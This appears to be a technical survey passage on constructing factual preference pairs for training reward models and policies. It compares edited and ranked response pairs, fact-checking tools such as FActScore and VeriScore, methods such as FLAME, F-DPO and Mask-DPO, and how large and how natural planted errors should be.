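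Label errors limit the accuracy a reward model can score. If a share e of the labels is wrong and the reward model's own mistakes are unrelated to those errors, a reward model with true accuracy a will score a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With 5% of labels wrong, a perfect reward model scores 95% and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86%. The best normal accuracy on RM-Bench is now 96.9%, so either no more than about 3% of the benchmark's labels are wrong, or the reward model with that score shares some of the labels' errors.

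Correctness is hard to label reliably. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset in which several people rated the correctness of the same response from 0 to 4. For 42% of responses, the ratings were at least 2 points apart. Raters may disagree about how much an error matters as well as whether there is one, so planting a known error, as RM-Bench does, should produce cleaner labels than asking people to rate natural errors.

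RewardBench 2 relies on agreement between two language models, which is weaker evidence than it appears. In an experiment by Gehrmann, several language models judged whether news summaries were supported by their source articles. They matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time, and the best one correlated less well with those labels (0.50) than a smaller model trained for the task (0.59). Two of the strongest, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time. If each was about 72% accurate, keeping only the cases where they agreed would raise the share of correct labels to just 75%. The human labels were noisy, with raters agreeing only 73% of the time, and checking a summary against an article is a different task from checking a claim against the world. But two models trained on similar data will often make the same mistakes, and a filter based on agreement won't remove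 them.

The same filter probably removes many of the most useful items. Two judges are most likely to disagree when at least one of them has not learned the relevant fact, so discarding disagreements leaves a test made largely of facts that strong language models recall reliably. A reward model could score in the high eighties on it and still miss most errors about minor officials, small towns or rarely prescribed drugs. Measuring sensitivity to such errors would require labels from a reference source instead of a model's judgement, with accuracy reported separately for well-known and obscure facts.

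## Constructing pairs of responses that differ only in their facts

A minimal factual pair can come from editing one response, or from fact-checking and ranking several natural responses. Editing gives close control over what differs, but the errors are artificial. Ranking finds natural errors, but the responses usually differ in length, style and coverage as well. Most of the methods described here rank natural responses and train a policy directly with DPO. Reward models use pairs of the same form, so most of the steps for constructing them also apply to reward models.

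### Editing one response

The inputs are a prompt, a response, a reference source such as Wikipedia, and a language model to write the edits.

1. Split the response into atomic claims and check each one against the source.
2. Choose one claim to change, and list any other claims that depend on it.
3. Have the model write replacement words for that claim alone. A program should insert them, so that the model can't reword anything else.
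4. Check both versions. The changed claim should be true in one and false in the other, and every other claim should get the same verdict in both.
5. Compare the length, formatting and tone of the two versions, and look for wording that gives away the edit.

The procedure also works in reverse, starting from a response with a natural error and correcting it.

An editor who works on whole sentences will often change several facts at once, so it helps to split responses into claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) reports an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in biographies by ChatGPT, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

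Suppose the prompt requests a short biography of Marie Curie and the response, invented for this example, is:

> Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and moved to Paris in 1891. In 1903 she shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband, Pierre Curie, and Henri Becquerel. In 1911 she won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering polonium and radium. She had two daughters and died in 1934 of a blood disease attributed to radiation.

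This has 13 atomic claims, all true: her birthplace, her birth year, the move to Paris in 1891, the physics prize in 1903, the two people she shared it with, her marriage to one of them, the chemistry prize in 1911, the eight-year gap between the prizes, the reason for the chemistry prize, her two daughters, and the year and cause of her death.

The editor first changes the date 1903 to 1905. This fails at step 4, because the next sentence still puts the physics prize eight years before 1911. A reward model could catch the error by subtraction, without using any facts about Curie, so the pair would mostly train consistency checking, which reward models already do fairly well. Changing "Eight" to "Six" removes the contradiction but makes a second claim false, so the pair is then usable only if the builder records it as having two errors.

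Listing dependencies in step 2 would have prevented this. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026), a supervised fine-tuning method unrelated to the preference dataset of the same name, extracts them automatically. It links each fact to the earlier text it relies on as evidence, and a sentence inherits risk of error from the sentences that support it. Someone building pairs could use the same links to find claims that nothing else depends on.

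Next the editor tries to replace Henri Becquerel, and the model returns "and, as is well known, Ernest Rutherford". The new claim is false and contradicts nothing else in the response, but it fails at step 5 because the model added "as is well known". One such pair does little harm, but if the model adds similar phrases to thousands of wrong versions, the reward model can learn to penalise the phrases and ignore the facts.

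A third edit changes "for discovering polonium and radium" to "for isolating radium". The edited claim is still true, because the Nobel citation includes both the discovery of the two elements and the isolation of radium. Without the check in step 4, the dataset would contain a correct response labeled as wrong.

The fourth edit changes "Warsaw" to "Krakow". No other claim depends on the city, the source plainly contradicts "Krakow", and both names have six letters. All 13 claims are true in the correct version and 12 are true in the wrong one, so the pair passes.

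### Kinds of error to include

A reward model trained only on swapped cities would learn a narrow skill. The table lists six kinds of error, each with an edit to the Curie response and a common reason such edits fail.

| Kind of error | Edit | Common failure |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | "Warsaw" to "Krakow" | The new name is rarer or looks out of place |
| Number | "two daughters" to "three daughters" | A list or total elsewhere no longer adds up |
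| Date | "1891" to "1894" | The order of events or someone's age becomes impossible |
| Relation | "her husband" to "her brother" | Other wording still implies the original relation |
| Cause | "attributed to radiation" to "attributed to mercury" | Experts dispute the cause, so the new claim is not clearly false |
| Unsupported addition | Insert "spoke fluent Danish" | The wrong version becomes longer |

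To keep an unsupported addition from changing the length, the editor can give the correct version a true detail of the same length, such as "spoke fluent Russian". Additions are easy to neglect because swapping words never produces them, yet they are common in practice. Min and colleagues classified 30 unsupported claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. Ten contradicted a name, number or date in a single Wikipedia sentence, and three contradicted a sentence less directly. Another seven could be identified only by reading the whole page, often because the page left out something it would have included if true. The remaining ten were mostly subjective statements and annotation mistakes. A model answering from memory may make a different mix of errors, and their severity matters as well as their kind.

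Some problems appear only across many pairs. If "Krakow" is always the wrong answer, a reward model can learn to penalize the word. To fix this, builders can add a pair about the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who was born in Krakow, with "Warsaw" as the error. Neither city then predicts the label by itself, and the reward model has to connect the city with the person. Builders can also mix pairs made by inserting an error with pairs made by correcting an error that was already there, so that the edited text is sometimes the chosen response. A simple test for remaining surface cues is to train a small classifier on features such as length, punctuation and word frequency. If it can pick out the wrong version in new pairs noticeably more than half the time, the pairs differ in more than their facts.

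Published pipelines often don't check that the two responses differ only in their facts. For RM-Bench, people checked both versions and most prompts were discarded, but it is a small test set. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes building a training set by prompting a language model to rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle errors while staying fluent, confident and plausible. None of the eight stages it describes compares the length or tone of the two versions, or confirms that the other claims are unchanged. A model told to sound confident might also make the wrong version more assertive than the right one, and a reward model trained on such pairs could then learn to penalise confidence.

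### Extracting and checking claims in natural responses

The second route uses a prompt, a language model, a claim extractor and a fact-checker with a reference source. The builder samples several responses, extracts and checks the claims in each, computes a score for each response, and labels the higher-scoring response in a pair as the chosen one. The builder then discards ties and pairs that differ too much in other ways. The quality of the labels depends on the extractor and the checker.

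FActScore is the older of the two main tools. A language model breaks the response into atomic facts. For each fact, the tool retrieves passages from Wikipedia, gives them to a second model along with the fact, and compares the probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". One variant also hides each token of the fact in turn, estimates how likely it is given the reference text, and counts the fact as supported only if it passes both tests. The score is factual precision, the share of facts that are supported, averaged over the prompts that the evaluated model answered. The method assumes that all facts are equally important and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies because biographies fit these assumptions reasonably well.

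The automatic scores can come very close to human ones on average. With the two-test variant, the average was within 1.4 percentage points of the human result for InstructGPT (an early OpenAI model) and within 0.4 for ChatGPT. Mistakes in opposite directions cancel in these averages, however. Labelling facts at random would also have come within about 8 points for both models, because their human scores, 42.5% and 58.3%, happen to be near 50%.

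Ranking two responses requires accurate verdicts on individual claims, which are harder to get. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao et al., 2024) tested similar checkers on responses in which people had marked the errors, and compared the checkers' rankings by number of errors with the human ranking. The best checker had a Kendall correlation of 0.34 with the human ranking, which fell to 0.25 when whole sentences were checked instead of atomic facts. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.34 means the checker ordered about 67% of response pairs the same way people did. If a reward model's training labels are right 67% of the time, the ideal score gap between the correct and the wrong response is only ln(0.67/0.33), or about 0.7 points. Labels should be more reliable when two responses differ a lot in accuracy, which is a reason to pair the best with the worst.

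FActScore works less well outside biographies, because it treats every statement as a fact to check. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a response that compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape. No source will support this, so the response loses marks for a harmless figure of speech. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It leaves out advice, opinion and fiction. It extracts claims from one sentence at a time, using up to three sentences before and one after as context, so that it can replace "she" with "Marie Curie". When human raters compared its claims with those from SAFE, an earlier tool that extracts everything, they preferred VeriScore's in 93% of cases.

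VeriScore then searches Google for each claim, retrieves up to ten results, and has a language model decide whether they support the claim. The response's score is F1@K, which combines precision with recall up to K claims. K is the median number of claims the compared models make for that kind of prompt, such as 26 for biographies and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. In May 2026, *Only Say What You Know* used VeriScore with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

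A claim that either tool marks "unsupported" may still be true. Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. In a separate analysis of GPT-4o's responses, VeriScore marked a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era as unsupported because no search result mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era. Supported claims tended to resemble encyclopedia entries. A response can therefore lose a comparison because its claims are hard to look up. Edited pairs can meet a higher standard because the builder knows the original claim and can require the source to contradict the new one.

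### Turning scores into pairs

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) built pairs from these scores using a method called FactTune. They sampled ten short biographies for each of 296 people. For each of 150 medical conditions, they asked six questions and sampled six answers to each. GPT-3.5 extracted the claims, and a small model checked them against Wikipedia as in FActScore. The researchers compared every possible pair of responses to the same prompt, preferred the one with the larger share of supported claims, and dropped ties. This gave at most 13,320 biography pairs (45 per person) and 13,500 medical pairs (15 per question).

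A second version of FactTune uses no reference source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the base model answers it 20 times. If the largest group of matching answers contains 14, the claim scores 0.7. The response's score is the average over its claims. The method works to the extent that a model's answers are more consistent when it knows the fact, but a widespread misconception can also score highly.

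The natural responses in a pair also differ in style, so training on them can change a model's style. GPT-4 judged one FactTune model's answers less conversational than the starting model's on 77.5% of 40 questions, and found the same for a second model on 65.6% of 32 questions. The tuned models wrote simpler, more direct sentences, and some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. One likely reason is that the more accurate samples were also plainer, so plainness became a spurious feature.

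FLAME adds two filters. Lin and colleagues first have a language model decide whether an instruction calls for factual knowledge, and build factual pairs only for those that do. They sample four responses to each such instruction and compute the share of facts in each response that are correct. The response with the highest share becomes the chosen one and the response with the lowest share the rejected one. They also score how well each response follows the instruction, from 1 to 5, and drop the pair if the two scores differ by more than 0.5.

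The numbers in this example are invented.

| Response | Share of facts correct | Instruction-following score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| B | 0.85 | 3.8 |
| C | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| D | 0.60 | 3.7 |

FLAME would pair A with D and then drop the pair, because their instruction-following scores differ by 0.8. A is the most accurate response but follows the instruction poorly, perhaps by answering only part of it, and a model trained on the pair could learn to do the same. FLAME also tested a variant that considers all six pairs and treats differences of less than 0.2 in factual share as ties. This variant would keep the pair of B and D. It raised the number of factual pairs from 3,315 to 5,126, but the trained policy was no more accurate and followed instructions slightly less well.

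The 0.5 rule makes the responses in a pair similar in overall quality, so these pairs are closer to minimal factual pairs than FactTune's are. The responses can still differ in length and wording, so they match much less closely than the responses in an edited pair.

### How the share of correct claims can favour short responses

Rewarding precision alone encourages models to say little. Min and colleagues found that facts later in a response are less often right, which strengthens this incentive. Writers tend to put well-known facts first, and early mistakes lead to later ones.

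Suppose a response makes 20 claims. Nine of the first ten are right but only seven of the last ten are, for a precision of 0.80. Deleting the second half raises precision to 0.90, so the truncated copy would rank higher by FActScore. The pair would teach a reward model to prefer stopping early, even though the longer response contains everything in the shorter one and seven more true claims.

F1@K can reverse this, depending on K. With K at 20, the full response scores 0.80 and the truncated one 0.60, because the truncated response's recall is only 9/20. With K at 10, the full response scores 0.89 and the truncated one 0.90. Since K is a median over the responses the builder compares, adding a verbose model can change which response scores higher. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K can unfairly penalise short, direct answers when other models add extra information.

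Policies trained on such rankings sometimes say less. In *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), training on pairs ranked by the share of correct sentences raised the factual score of a Llama model's biographies from 30.3% to 39.4%. The average number of incorrect facts per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. In Tian and colleagues' biographies from Llama 2, by contrast, correct facts rose from 12.2 to 17.1 while incorrect ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0. Their training samples were all short paragraphs, so the model may have had little to gain from writing less.

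Builders can limit the problem by pairing only responses with similar numbers of claims. FActScore has an optional penalty for responses with fewer than 10 facts, but it doesn't distinguish a response with 12 facts from one with 40.

### Relabelling existing pairs

Large preference datasets already contain many factual errors, and labellers sometimes prefer the responses that contain them. Chaduvula and colleagues give the example of a labeller who prefers a confident answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital over the single word "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, starts with about 80,000 pairs from a Skywork preference dataset. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, classifies each response as factual or hallucinated, meaning that it contains invented or false information. If the chosen response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps their preference labels.

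Swapped pairs are especially useful for reducing a reward model's reliance on style, because something other than the facts led to their original labels. In the Sydney example, the model learns from the corrected pair that a short right answer is better than a longer wrong one, which it can't learn from a minimal factual pair.

The researchers also added the edited responses described earlier, which contain planted errors. After balancing, the dataset had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 the chosen response is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, in 15,000 both are factual, and in 10,000 both are hallucinated. In the last two groups, the original preference still determines which response is chosen.

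F-DPO gives extra weight to the first group by adding a margin to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β(m − λΔh))

Here m measures, on a log scale, how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. Δh is the rejected response's label minus the chosen one's, so it is 1 when only the rejected response is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets the size of the margin and was 100 in the main experiments.

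The margin keeps factual pairs from losing influence once the policy begins to rank them correctly. For example, if β = 0.1 and training has raised m to 30, an ordinary pair has βm = 3 and a weight of about 0.05 in the next update. For a pair with a factual difference, the value inside σ is 0.1 × (30 − 100) = −7, so its weight is still above 0.99, about 20 times as large.

F-DPO reduced the hallucination rate of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, from 0.424 to 0.084, while standard DPO reduced it to 0.302. Adding only label swapping to standard DPO gave 0.280, and adding only the margin gave 0.150, so most of the improvement over standard DPO came from the margin. The experiments did not test how much the planted errors contributed.

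These figures probably overstate the gain. The hallucination rate is the share of responses that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10, and the same model had labelled the training data. Its labelling instructions also counted vague, unverifiable or incomplete responses as hallucinated, so some of the swaps reward completeness or precision instead of truth. The prompts in the main test came from the same dataset as the training pairs. On AlpacaEval, a separate set of 805 requests, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate rose from 0.017 to 0.030, or from about 14 responses to 24. However, a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and this is some evidence of broader improvement.

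### Masking the sentences that do not match the label

Even a correctly labelled pair gives a misleading training signal when both responses mix true and false sentences. Suppose the chosen response has four true sentences and one false one, while the rejected response has two true and three false. Standard DPO makes every sentence in the chosen response more likely, including the false one, and every sentence in the rejected response less likely, including the two true ones.

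Mask-DPO removes the mismatched sentences from the loss. Gu and colleagues sample several responses from the policy and use ANAH-v2, a model trained to detect hallucinations, to label every sentence. They pair the response with the highest share of correct sentences with the one that has the lowest. The probability of a response is a product over its sentences, so its log-ratio in the DPO loss is a sum:

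log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] = Σ log [π(s_i | x, earlier sentences) / π_ref(s_i | x, earlier sentences)]

Mask-DPO keeps only the terms for true sentences in the chosen response and false sentences in the rejected one. In the example, it raises the probability of four sentences and lowers that of three. The other three sentences remain in the text only as context.

With Llama 3.1 8B, training with masking raised the share of correct sentences in answers on new topics from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for standard DPO on the same kind of data. ANAH-v2 both labelled the training data and scored this test. With FActScore as the scorer, the shares were 19.4% before training, 23.4% with standard DPO and 25.6% with masking, so masking's advantage over standard DPO was about 2 points instead of 9.

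Gu and colleagues also compared covering more topics with asking more questions per topic, keeping the total at 2,682 questions. One question on each of 2,682 topics gave 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. This result favors spreading a limited number of questions over more topics.

Edited pairs need much less masking. The text before the edit is identical in both responses, so its probability terms cancel exactly in DPO. The sentences after the edit have the same words but a slightly different context, so their terms cancel only approximately.

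### Using the same pairs for a reward model

FactTune, FLAME, F-DPO and Mask-DPO all train the policy directly. FLAME and Mask-DPO use fact-checkers that their developers call reward models, but these label or rank the data and do not learn from the resulting pairs. Results from these four methods show that their pairs can improve a policy, but they don't measure how sensitive a reward model trained on those pairs would be to factual differences. Crome does train a reward model on edited pairs.

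FactTune's rankings, FLAME's filters and F-DPO's swapped labels would work unchanged for a reward model. The margin needs only a small adjustment:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − margin)

Masking is harder to transfer because an ordinary reward model gives one score to the whole response. A developer would need either a model that scores sentences individually or pairs of responses similar enough that there is little to mask.

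The choice of model to sample from also affects whether training on the pairs makes a policy more factual. Lin and colleagues used biographies from a model with access to retrieved documents as the chosen responses, and the policy's own biographies as the rejected ones. The chosen biographies were more accurate, but training on these pairs lowered the policy's FActScore from 35.7% to 23.5%. Pairs made by ranking the policy's own samples raised the score from 37.9% to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the first kind of pair pushes a policy to state things it hasn't learned. A reward model doesn't have to produce the chosen response, so it may avoid that problem, but it could learn to reward the style of retrieved text instead of factual accuracy.

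Reward models also have difficulty with unfamiliar facts. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, trained reward models to label single answers as correct or incorrect. Half of the familiar training examples were correct, while the unfamiliar ones were all correct for one model and all incorrect for the other. On unfamiliar test questions, the first model tended to call answers correct and the second tended to call them incorrect, whatever the truth. Pairs might not produce quite the same effect as single labelled answers, but it would be prudent to balance obscure facts between chosen and rejected responses. Editing does this automatically, since every obscure claim appears once in a true form and once in a false one. In ranked data, claims about an obscure topic may be mostly wrong, and the winning response may simply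 be the one that makes the fewest of them.

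## How large and how natural the errors in training pairs should be

Anyone who edits a response to make a training pair has to decide how many errors to introduce. The Marie Curie biography could have one false claim or six, and the number affects what a reward model learns from the pair and how quickly it learns.

One reason to put only a single error in the worse response is that the reward model then has little else to learn from. A response with six errors is more likely to contradict itself or sound odd, and a reward model can penalise either without checking any facts. Small errors are also the most worth catching, since a good policy rarely gets half its claims wrong.

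The argument against single-error pairs is that they give a weak training signal and their labels are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a reward model has one feature that counts false claims, and each false claim lowers the score by w. If two responses differ by k false claims, their scores differ by wk, and training on the pair increases w in proportion to k(1 − σ(wk)). At the start of training, when w is zero, this quantity is 0.5 for a single-error pair and 3 for a six-error pair. Pairs with more errors are also more likely to be labelled correctly. If one edit in ten accidentally leaves its claim true, a tenth of single-error pairs contain two equally good responses, compared with only about one in a thousand three-error pairs.

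The advantage reverses later in training. Once the model deducts one point per error, the six-error pair produces a gradient of 0.015 and the single-error pair produces one of 0.27, about 18 times as large. In this simple model, training therefore benefits from large differences at first and small ones later. Real networks have no single feature that counts errors, though, so the question needs experiments.

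### Planting more errors in each response

In *SeaPO*, Rao, Liao and colleagues (2025) varied the number of planted errors directly. They took good responses from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite them at four levels of severity: minor (few errors), moderate, major (many errors) and critical (almost entirely wrong). They then trained the same model with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses labelled good or bad. A separate language model, instructed to ignore factual errors, rated the writing quality of a sample of the rewrites from 1 to 10.

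| Planted errors | Average of seven scores | TruthfulQA | MATH | GSM8K | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 64.3 | 42.4 | 47.2 | 72.5 | – |
| Minor | 66.4 | 49.8 | 57.3 | 64.4 | 7.30 |
| Moderate | 67.4 | 52.3 | 56.7 | 67.6 | 7.05 |
| Major | 68.5 | 55.6 | 56.6 | 70.8 | 6.51 |
| Critical | 64.4 | 45.7 | 53.3 | 62.1 | 3.46 |

Training on major errors gave the best average score, 2.1 points above training on minor ones. All of that advantage came from TruthfulQA and GSM8K, and on GSM8K, training on errors of any severity did worse than no extra training. On MATH, a set of competition problems, minor errors did slightly better than major ones. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, hardly changed at any level of severity.

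The writing scores suggest why training on critical errors failed. Those responses were bad in almost every way, so a model could learn to avoid them without learning anything about facts. Writing quality also fell from the minor to the major level, so the levels differ in more than the number of errors.

The kind of error mattered as well. When Rao and colleagues asked for wrong responses with invented information, the TruthfulQA score rose to 60.8. A dataset with equal shares of factual mistakes, faulty logic and invented information scored 60.2, with an overall average of 70.2. But when each wrong response contained all three kinds of error, TruthfulQA reached only 50.2. For truthfulness, spreading the different errors across responses worked much better than combining them in each one, which suggests that more errors per response are not always better.

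### Keeping the pairs with the widest score gaps

Another way to get large differences is to select them from existing data. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness. They used this model to compute the absolute score gap for every training pair, then trained a new reward model only on the pairs with the widest gaps.

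Lin and colleagues justify this by the error that single labels introduce into the loss. If a share p of people would prefer the chosen response, the ideal loss gives weight p to that order and 1 − p to the opposite order. A dataset with one label per pair gives them weights of 1 and 0. The resulting squared error in the loss for a single pair is (1 − p)²d², where d is the gap between the two responses' scores. Lin and colleagues average (1 − p)² and d² separately and conclude that the error is smaller when p is high and varies little between pairs.

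However, the factors are not independent, because d grows with p. If a reward model's scores match people's preferences exactly, then p = σ(d). In that case the error is zero at d = 0, rises to a peak near d = 1.3, and then falls. The derivation is therefore a reason to prefer a gap of 3 over a gap of 1, but not a reason to drop pairs with gaps near zero.

The experiments are more persuasive. GPT-4 compared responses from PPO-trained policies with the chosen responses in the dataset. The Llama 2 policy won 80.1% of comparisons when its reward model was trained on all the data, and 89.8% when it was trained on the 60% of pairs with the widest gaps. Mistral 7B improved from 64.3% to 75.0% with half the data, and a 3-billion-parameter model improved from 64.8% to 69.9% with 40%. Random subsets gave much worse results. These figures are the best over several fractions, so they slightly overstate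 the method's benefit. Cutting the data too far made policies worse again.

Filtering barely changed the reward models' accuracy on test pairs, but it raised their "calibrated accuracy", the average of σ(d), which increases as correct gaps widen. Under PPO, the wider gaps can be enough to change the policy, even when accuracy stays about the same.

Narrow-gap pairs probably did harm because their labels were unreliable. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs twelve times each. Among the fifth of pairs with the narrowest gaps, GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time, compared with 83% of the time among the fifth with the widest gaps.

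Filtering planted pairs by score gap would remove some of the most useful ones. The pair about Schrödinger's cat, with a gap of 0.01, would be among the first removed. A narrow gap on a checked factual pair means that the reward model has missed an error, whereas in HH-RLHF it often means that the better response is unclear.

### Errors of about ten tokens

The best evidence that very small edits can be useful comes from work on mathematics. In *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024) had a model solve each problem five times and then edit individual steps of a correct solution by replacing, swapping or deleting about ten tokens. Typical edits changed a number, substituted a wrong value or left out a term. They paired each edited step with the original and trained the policy on these pairs with a variant of DPO. They also included ordinary pairs, each with a correct and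 an incorrect solution sampled from the model.

Qwen2-7B's accuracy on MATH rose from 52.2% to 58.1% with edited pairs alone, 58.2% with sampled pairs alone and 59.9% with both. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern with smaller gains. The larger number of pairs in the combination doesn't by itself explain the improvement, since adding more edited pairs per problem made Qwen worse.

The 59.9% came from a random mix of error types, while datasets dominated by one type scored between 58.6% and 59.0%. MATH has 5,000 test problems, so each score has a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The result is therefore only weak evidence for variety, although it agrees with SeaPO's.

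Training a policy on pairs of nearly identical responses can lower the probability of the correct response as well as the wrong one, because the two share most of their words. Xu and colleagues added a loss term that raises the correct response's probability whenever it falls below its starting value, which improved MATH accuracy by about half a point. A reward model doesn't need this term because it doesn't generate text.

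### Why the results differ

| Study | What varied | Model trained | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | Number of planted errors | Policy | Many errors, short of a response that is wrong throughout |
| Lin and colleagues | Score gap on ordinary pairs | Reward model, then policy | The 40–60% of pairs with the widest gaps |
| Xu and colleagues | Type of small error | Policy | A random mix |

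These results conflict less than they seem to. A ten-token edit can do a lot of damage in mathematics, where one wrong digit can ruin the answer, whereas one wrong date in a biography leaves every other claim intact. An edit that is "minor" in SeaPO's sense may therefore do much less damage to a chat response than a ten-token edit does to a proof.

Policies and reward models also have different tasks. Training a policy makes particular wrong text less likely, and a response with many errors contains more of that text. A reward model has to score responses it has never seen, including ones with a single mistake. Of these studies, only Lin and colleagues trained reward models, and they neither planted nor counted errors, so the best number of factual errors for training a reward model still has to be inferred from related results.

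### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Training on planted errors is useful only if it also helps a reward model detect the mistakes that policies make unprompted. For the factuality set in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried using wrong answers with natural errors from ordinary responses, wrong answers from models told to make subtle mistakes, and a mixture of both. Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers were natural. The researchers kept the mixture because natural errors alone gave too few items.

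They also report a correlation above 0.85 between scores on different versions of the set. The comparison appears to be between items whose four responses come from one model and items that mix responses from several, not between planted and natural errors. Even a high correlation between scores on planted and natural errors would show only that better reward models do better on both, not that the two kinds of error are interchangeable.

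Natural errors are harder to detect, plausibly because a model told to plant an error has to know the truth first, so its errors tend to involve familiar facts. Natural errors often occur where a model lacks knowledge, and the reward model may lack the same knowledge. Giving the editor a reference source should help, because it can then falsify obscure claims too.

*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem even in tasks that require no knowledge of the world. The researchers trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. One in five solutions contained planted errors, each followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They then gave the models unfinished solutions that ended in an error and checked whether the models flagged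 it.

On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 flagged 94% of planted errors but only 8% of errors that a version of the same model had made naturally. On multiplication, Gemma 3 flagged 83% of planted errors and 20% of natural ones. The exception was Qwen on multiplication, which flagged all the planted errors and 78% of the natural ones, though it corrected only 40% of the natural ones. Training with planted errors raised final accuracy on Sudoku by about 10 points for two of the three models, but had little effect on multiplication.

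Individually, the planted errors were realistic. In multiplication, 10,000 samples from the error generator exactly reproduced between 95% and 99% of the models' real errors. But the generator put errors at random places, while a model makes its own errors where it already favors the wrong step. Wu and colleagues also noticed that a model often repeated the original mistake after flagging it.

A reward model usually judges text written by another model, so it should do better than a model checking its own work, but it may still share blind spots with the model that wrote the text. It may therefore not be enough for planted errors to be worded like natural ones. They should also involve the kinds of fact that the policy gets wrong.

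### Detecting the editor's habits

Language models often insert errors clumsily. One of SeaPO's examples replaces atoms with "tiny invisible fairies", and SeaPO's responses with invented information were noticeably shorter than the originals. When Wu and colleagues prompted language models to write errors, the models often pointed out the mistake or made implausible ones. The size of the editor, the model that inserts the errors, also matters. When Rao and colleagues used an editor with 1.5 billion parameters, the TruthfulQA score rose only from 42.4 to 44.8, while editors with 7 and 72 billion parameters both raised it to 60.2.

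Human editors also have habits that can mislead a model. In *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Joshi and He (2021) studied edits for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Crowdworkers had changed sentences just enough to change the right answer. Sentences with words such as "not" were already more likely to be labelled contradictions, and the edits strengthened this pattern. On test examples where a negation did not signal a contradiction, models trained on the edited data scored 49.6%, while models trained on the same amount of unedited data scored 57.5%.

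A placebo edit can show whether a reward model has learned such habits. The same editor, with the same instructions about length and tone, replaces one true claim with another. In the Curie biography, the placebo could change "born in Warsaw" to "raised in Warsaw", and the error could change it to "raised in Krakow". A reward model that responds to facts should score the placebo about the same as the original.

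Suppose the original scores 3.0, the placebo 2.4 and the version with the planted error 2.1. The error appears to lower the score by 0.9 points, but the editing accounts for 0.6 of that and the falsehood for only 0.3. This reward model would rank every such planted pair correctly. But if the editor corrected a natural error, the score would rise by 0.3 points for accuracy and fall by 0.6 for the editing, so the corrected response would score lower than the uncorrected one. A single placebo could score lower for a reason other than the editing, such as being less informative, so the test needs many of them. Errors written by a different editor, or natural errors, would provide a further check.

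### When edits cover only some of the facts

An editor who always changes the same kind of fact can cause problems, even without other habits. The theory behind this comes from research on counterfactually augmented data, in which people edit examples to reverse their labels.

*Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) begins by explaining why such edits help. In its simplest model, one feature causes the label and another tends to accompany that feature. A linear model that can measure the first feature perfectly gives the second no weight. If the measurement is noisy, the second becomes useful as a substitute. If accuracy is the cause, length is the accompanying feature, and every coefficient and variance in the model is set to 1, then the weights without measurement noise are 1 on accuracy and 0 on length. Noise with a variance of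 1 changes them to 0.6 and 0.2, and a variance of 4 changes them to 0.27 and 0.36. A reward model with patchy knowledge is in much the same position, because it can measure length exactly but accuracy only roughly. Edits that change accuracy but not length remove the connection between length and the label, so the weight on length returns to zero even with the noise.

Joshi and He show that when edits change only some of the features that matter, a model can learn to ignore the others. Suppose a model labels single responses as good or bad using the accuracy of their dates, the accuracy of their causal claims, and their length. All three correlate with the labels in the original data, but length won't at test time. An editor copies each response and changes only the dates, which reverses the label. Each original and its copy have the same causal claims and length but opposite labels, so the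 best-fitting weight on both of those features is zero. This removes the model's reliance on length, which is useful, but also makes it ignore errors in causal claims.

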